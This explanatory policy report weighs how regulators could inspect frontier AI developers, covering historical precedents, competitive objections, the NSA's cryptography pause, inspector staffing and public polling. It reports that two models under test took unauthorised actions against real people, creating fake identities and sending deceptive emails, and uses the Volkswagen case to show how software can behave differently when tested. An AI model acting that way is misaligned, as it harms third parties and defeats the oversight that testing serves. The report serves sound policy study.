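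Enforcing a cap on AI training computation resembles the chemical case, because frontier training needs large, recognisable clusters of chips. Retraining an existing model for a dangerous purpose is closer to the biological case, and routine visits to declared sites would miss much of it.

### Volkswagen and the announced test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way. It used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted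 the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models.

In the Volkswagen case, regulators had the right to test every car, but they always tested in the same way. For AI, the equivalent of testing a car on the road is testing a model through ordinary customer accounts. The case also shows that control over approval for sale is useful, since Volkswagen kept up its explanations until it stood to lose a year's sales.

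### Where the comparisons break down

| Case | Basis for access | What inspectors could examine | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firms | Proposed federal rule | Source code, change records and logs | The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 |
| Huawei | Agreement with the British government | Source code and equipment | Inspectors found serious flaws but took nine years to match eight builds |
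| TikTok | Draft security agreement | Source code, through Oracle | The government refused to sign, and Congress required a sale |
| Nuclear plants | Federal law and regulations | The whole plant, its records and its staff | Inspectors have worked on site since the 1970s |
| Slot machines | State approval law | Software before approval, fingerprints afterwards | Checks are routine, though one insider cheated |
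| Chemical weapons | Treaty | Almost any site, with managed access | No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021 |
| Biological weapons | Draft protocol | A selection of declared sites | Talks collapsed in 2001 |
| Volkswagen | Emissions law | Cars in a laboratory | Software evaded the tests until researchers measured cars on the road |

The slot-machine comparison fails mainly because AI products change often. A casino can run the same approved program for years, but a developer may alter a model, its instructions or its filters every week. If each change needed approval, the regulator would either delay harmless updates or start to approve changes without examining them. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, and in that time a chatbot that changed weekly would have gone through about 100 versions. A regulator would have to define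 which changes are large enough to need new tests, for example any further training above a certain amount of computation, and developers could log the rest.

Models are also much easier to copy than anything in the older cases. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Under the chemical treaty, the host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. The operator of a weapons plant can't hide much in that time, because tanks are hard to move and chemical traces are hard to remove. An AI company could copy a forbidden model to another country and delete the original within hours. Inspectors would need the power to freeze logs and file transfers as soon as they gave notice, or to inspect without notice.

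A nuclear inspector can work at the reactor site, but a frontier AI developer has no single equivalent site. Its researchers may work in San Francisco while its chips are in several states, some in data centres that belong to cloud companies. An inspector at headquarters would meet the researchers and see the logs they use, but would have to rely on the developer for the number of chips. An inspector at a data centre could count the chips without learning what they were being used for. A resident inspection programme for AI would need inspectors in both places, with the right to share what they find with each other.

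The trading and TikTok cases both concerned software whose behavior could be observed from outside the company. Exchanges record every order, so the CFTC could compare a firm's code with what the firm had done in the market. TikTok's users could at least see what the app showed them. Nobody outside a developer has a comparable record of a model that only its own staff use. Outside researchers also can't try an unreleased model by opening a customer account, the way Volkswagen's critics could rent a car and drive it.

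## Competition, cost and the regulator's own capacity

An inspector with access to a developer learns things its rivals would pay to know. Developers raise this and several other competitive objections to inspection. They have a reason to exaggerate, since most companies would rather not be inspected, but some of the objections are sound.

### Leaks through people

Most specialists who can inspect frontier models come from the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who move from a developer to an inspectorate can also move back, and by then may have seen several competitors' methods.

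An auditor with several clients could carry one developer's secrets to another without changing jobs. METR's inquiry at OpenAI overlapped with its work at Anthropic for a few days in August 2026. Anthropic said it redacted METR's findings to protect confidential information from other developers, so companies do take this risk seriously. But the published evidence is mostly warnings rather than cases in which an inspector passed on a secret.

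A developer's own employees can also take secrets with them when they leave, and they know far more than an inspector could learn in a month. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to found a startup (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A law could bar inspectors from joining another developer for a year or two. That would probably reduce leaks, but it would also make it harder to hire inspectors, who already earn less than they could in industry.

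### Theft from the government

If a government takes a copy of a model, thieves have a second place to steal it from. American intelligence officials seem at least as worried about theft from the developers, which are responsible for their own security. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports a fear among them that China could steal the developers' cryptography research.

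Nolan reports that the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models would keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs. That should make theft harder, but the framework would also limit access for the developer's own employees during the review, which could last 30 days. A company that uses its newest model for research could lose up to a month of that work, which may hurt its competitive position more than the risk of theft. Inspecting the model on the developer's servers avoids creating a second copy and, in most cases, restricting employees' access.

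### Fixed costs for small developers

Small companies object that an inspection costs them nearly as much as it costs large companies. Reliable cost figures are scarce, but if hosting inspectors cost every developer, for example, $2 million a year in staff time, computing and legal advice, it would add 10% to the spending of a startup that spends $20 million. The smallest company that the FRONTIER Act would treat as a "large" developer spends about $333 million a year on AI, so its spending would rise by 0.6%. The increase would be 0.06% for the smallest "very large" developer.

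The burden is therefore very unequal, but it is serious only for companies well below the bill's thresholds. Exempting them answers most of the objection. The exemption leaves a gap, however, because a small company can cheaply retrain an existing open model for a dangerous purpose. A regulator could partly close this gap by testing such models without fully inspecting the company.

### Foreign and open-weight rivals

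Another objection is that inspection slows the companies that submit to it while their rivals carry on. A person familiar with restrictions on Anthropic's cryptography research told Reuters that the company had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). If the 90-day figure is right, a 30-day review would use up a third of the American lead.

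That comparison overstates how much inspection would slow a developer. A review before release delays sales, but the developer can continue its research unless officials lock its staff out, and it can run its own final tests during the review. Anthropic's two months came from halting one line of research, which is a restriction rather than an inspection. The 90-day figure also comes from an anonymous source describing unattributed estimates, and AI researchers were frustrated with the pause.

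The uneven treatment of rivals is better documented. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that American companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that many of the best open models are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the framework could give China's open-source companies a "boost".

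American companies that release their weights disagree about whether the exclusion helps or hurts them. Nolan reports that some people expect it to help companies trying to catch up, since they will face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Both could be right, because banks are more likely than hobbyists to care about approval.

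None of this is an argument against inspection in general. A regulator can download an open model and examine its weights without permission, so it can test a Chinese open model more deeply than an American closed one that it can only query. It still wouldn't have the developer's records, and it couldn't recall the copies. A law can also apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU's does. The United States chose a voluntary framework, which companies join partly to stay on good terms with the government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that."

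### Early knowledge of the rules

The complaint that favoured companies learn the rules first is the best supported, because the White House has openly declined to publish its framework. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it. Officials reportedly told them to submit models that were nearly ready to launch rather than early versions. The source also said officials had not clearly defined two of the main criteria, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk".

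A company that was briefed on the framework can plan its launch around the review and ask officials what the vague terms mean. Without a briefing, a company may not know whether its model qualifies, and people in the industry worry that such companies will stay out of the review for that reason, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The review would then give the government little information about the developers it knows least about.

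Choosing "trusted partners", who get powerful models early, could also distort competition among customers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Executive Order 14409 sets no public criteria for choosing them, and proposes that the standards agency NIST publish some. Keeping the test questions secret is justified, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the definitions, the timetable and the rules for choosing partners.

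### What the state may want for itself

A government can use what an inspector finds for purposes other than enforcement. It buys AI systems, so officials who know a developer's weaknesses or costs could bargain harder over a contract. It may also want its own companies to beat foreign rivals. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) requests more money for CAISI partly to advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A European developer might reasonably hesitate to give CAISI an unreleased model. An American developer could have similar doubts about the AI Office, because the European Commission has it promote AI innovation as well as enforce the rules.

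These double roles don't prove that either body has passed a secret to a national champion. A law can reduce the risk by forbidding officials to use inspection findings for purchasing or industrial policy, and by separating inspectors from the staff who work in those areas.

An intelligence service has a more direct interest. The NSA protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, and the events of late 2026 gave it early knowledge useful for both. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help break encryption. According to the Reuters story, all three paused this research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had stopped by October, and Google stopped in November.

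On 2 December the government disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Their statement is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but weak evidence about any disagreement with the government, because the government helped decide what they could say.

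Reuters' sources say the NSA is also considering rules for such research. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography, developers would limit what customers could discover with commercial models, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

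On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). VandeHei also reports the request, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. The reports seem credible because several news organisations reached the same conclusion, though they may have shared some sources.

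A flaw in encryption is most valuable to a code-breaker while few people know about it. An agency that sees the flaw first could warn the public, use it against foreign targets, or use it for a while before warning the public. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, who told Reuters that the problem with the NSA is not knowing "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

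There is some evidence that the government put defence ahead of spying in this case. VandeHei says the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, and it urged users to replace the vulnerable systems, which would make the flaws less useful for spying. However, the government knew of the companies' progress months before the public did, and neither it nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. The delay may have been necessary to prepare the defence, but outsiders can't check that.

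The pause could also discourage developers from reporting to an inspector. These companies told the government what they had found, and their research then stopped. Another company might delay reporting a similar discovery or avoid looking for one. A regulator can limit this effect by separating the duty to report from any decision to restrict research, and by giving the company a way to challenge the restriction.

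Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The current trend is in the other direction. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no models, so this is hard to confirm. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. In December, Soghoian observed in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Silence at NIST, panic on X* that NIST, which owns the civilian encryption standards, had said very little about the weaknesses.

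VandeHei's main argument for having the NSA test the top models is that no other federal agency has the people and skills to do it. If he is right, moving the work to a civilian agency would achieve little until that agency could hire people with those skills.

### Staff, money and pay

| | EU AI Office | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, with 71 in the two units that enforce the rules on models | $11 million would pay 44 people at the top federal rate | More than 100 technical staff |
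| Money | €46.5 million in 2025 | $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 | £100 million to start with |
| Pay | About €4,450 to €6,450 a month, before allowances, for the contract grade it is recruiting | Up to about $250,000 a year | Up to £145,000 a year |

Each of these numbers comes from someone with a stake in it. The Commission's technology chief gave the total for the AI Office when a member of the European Parliament asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Agence Europe, she added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. The figure of 71, from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, is more useful here because it leaves out staff who do unrelated work. The article also reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

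In its recruitment notice, the European Commission (2026) expects to add about 40 contract posts for enforcement in 2027, for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. It may postpone or cancel them depending on budget talks. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, so the Commission would still be about 50 short.

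The pay range in the table, roughly €53,000 to €77,000 a year, comes from a vacancy for the same grade elsewhere in the Commission, advertised on EU Bubble Jobs. Britain's institute can offer much more because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salary. What appears to be one of its advertisements, on Jobijoba, lists a salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Both bodies' funding figures come from the same article. The British figure is the institute's initial funding, so it isn't directly comparable with a yearly budget.

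UK AISI's job advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) calls the institute the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind, and the figures in the table are consistent with that claim. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, although some jobs require a security clearance and several years' residence in Britain. If the NSA's proposed clearance rule applied to inspectors as well as developers, the United States would have a much smaller pool to hire from.

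NIST puts CAISI's budget at $11 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts it at $15 million. They may be counting different things, but both figures are small. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes the top federal salary as a fraction of what industry pays even a typical AI specialist. The institute is arguing for reform, but few people in the field would dispute the gap.

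Good pay and plenty of staff don't guarantee safe testing. Nolan reports that in July two models under test at the British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring. A regulator that tests models without their safeguards therefore needs engineers who can contain them, as well as evaluators.

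### How many inspectors it would take

The estimate below assumes that a regulator oversees ten frontier developers, each of which releases four major models a year. It allows four weeks for each model, based on the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The team sizes for the tests, the preparation time and the number of incidents are also assumptions. The other figures are based on METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

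| Task | Assumption | Inspector-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing 40 models | Four people for four weeks each | 640 |
| Preparing the tests and writing reports | As long again | 640 |
| Inspecting records at ten developers | 2.5 people for 11 weeks each | 275 |
| Investigating five incidents | Three people for three weeks each | 45 |
| Total | | 1,600 |

If an inspector works 44 weeks a year, the regulator needs about 36 inspectors. Adding one lawyer, security engineer or manager for each inspector brings the total to about 73 people, roughly the number now in the AI Office's two enforcement units. But those units have other duties, and many of their staff are not model evaluators. Pour Demain's figure of 160 is higher, possibly because supervision also includes smaller providers, complaints and paperwork.

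The result depends mostly on how long the tests take. With teams of three and one-week visits, the total falls to 560 inspector-weeks, or 13 inspectors. With teams of four and eight-week visits, it rises to 2,880 inspector-weeks, or 65 inspectors. The middle estimate is close to what Britain's Huawei centre achieved in 2019, when 39 staff completed 46 evaluations. AI tools could reduce the work, as they did when METR used them to read OpenAI's logs, but people would have to check the important findings.

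Releases also tend to bunch together. If developers spread them evenly over the year, forty visits of four weeks each would mean about three at a time. But if six companies wanted to launch in the same month, the regulator would need 24 people for the tests alone. With fewer, it would have to make some companies wait, causing the delay that developers complain about.

The regulator could afford the salaries, since 36 inspectors at $250,000 each would cost $9 million a year. Computing might cost more. METR used about $400,000 of free credits in its OpenAI inquiry, and spending that much on each of 40 models would cost $16 million, more than CAISI's whole budget. Together, salaries and computing would take up most of the $28 million that NIST has requested, before CAISI paid for anything else. A law could make developers supply the computing, as signatories of the EU code already promise to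 do for outside evaluators. Finding 36 people who can do the job and will accept the pay is a harder problem for the regulator.

### What the public supports

In polls, large majorities of Americans favour compulsory checks. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one. Only 9% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to protect the public.

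A University of Maryland poll, which is closer to the question of inspection, found 78% in favour of letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats, at 82% and 78%. Overall support had barely changed from 77% in 2024.

Campaign groups have published similar results. In a poll commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules, 71% of Republican voters chose mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% release without testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The group had a reason to commission and publicise a favourable poll, but the result fits those from pollsters with less at stake.

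It is easy to support such a review in the abstract, and most people have probably never had to weigh one against its costs. A 2025 Gallup survey did include one cost, slower AI development, and 80% still wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). But people who support rules or audits may not want officials to read a company's model weights or enter its offices.

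Specialists' views are harder to measure. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter chose to sign it, so they aren't a representative sample of the field.

The public is less sure about who should inspect. In the Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should run safety tests. Most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more on AI safety, only 38% of Republicans chose the government, and they were the group most likely to do so. A legislature that gave inspection powers only to officials might therefore find less support than the 89% for independent review suggests.
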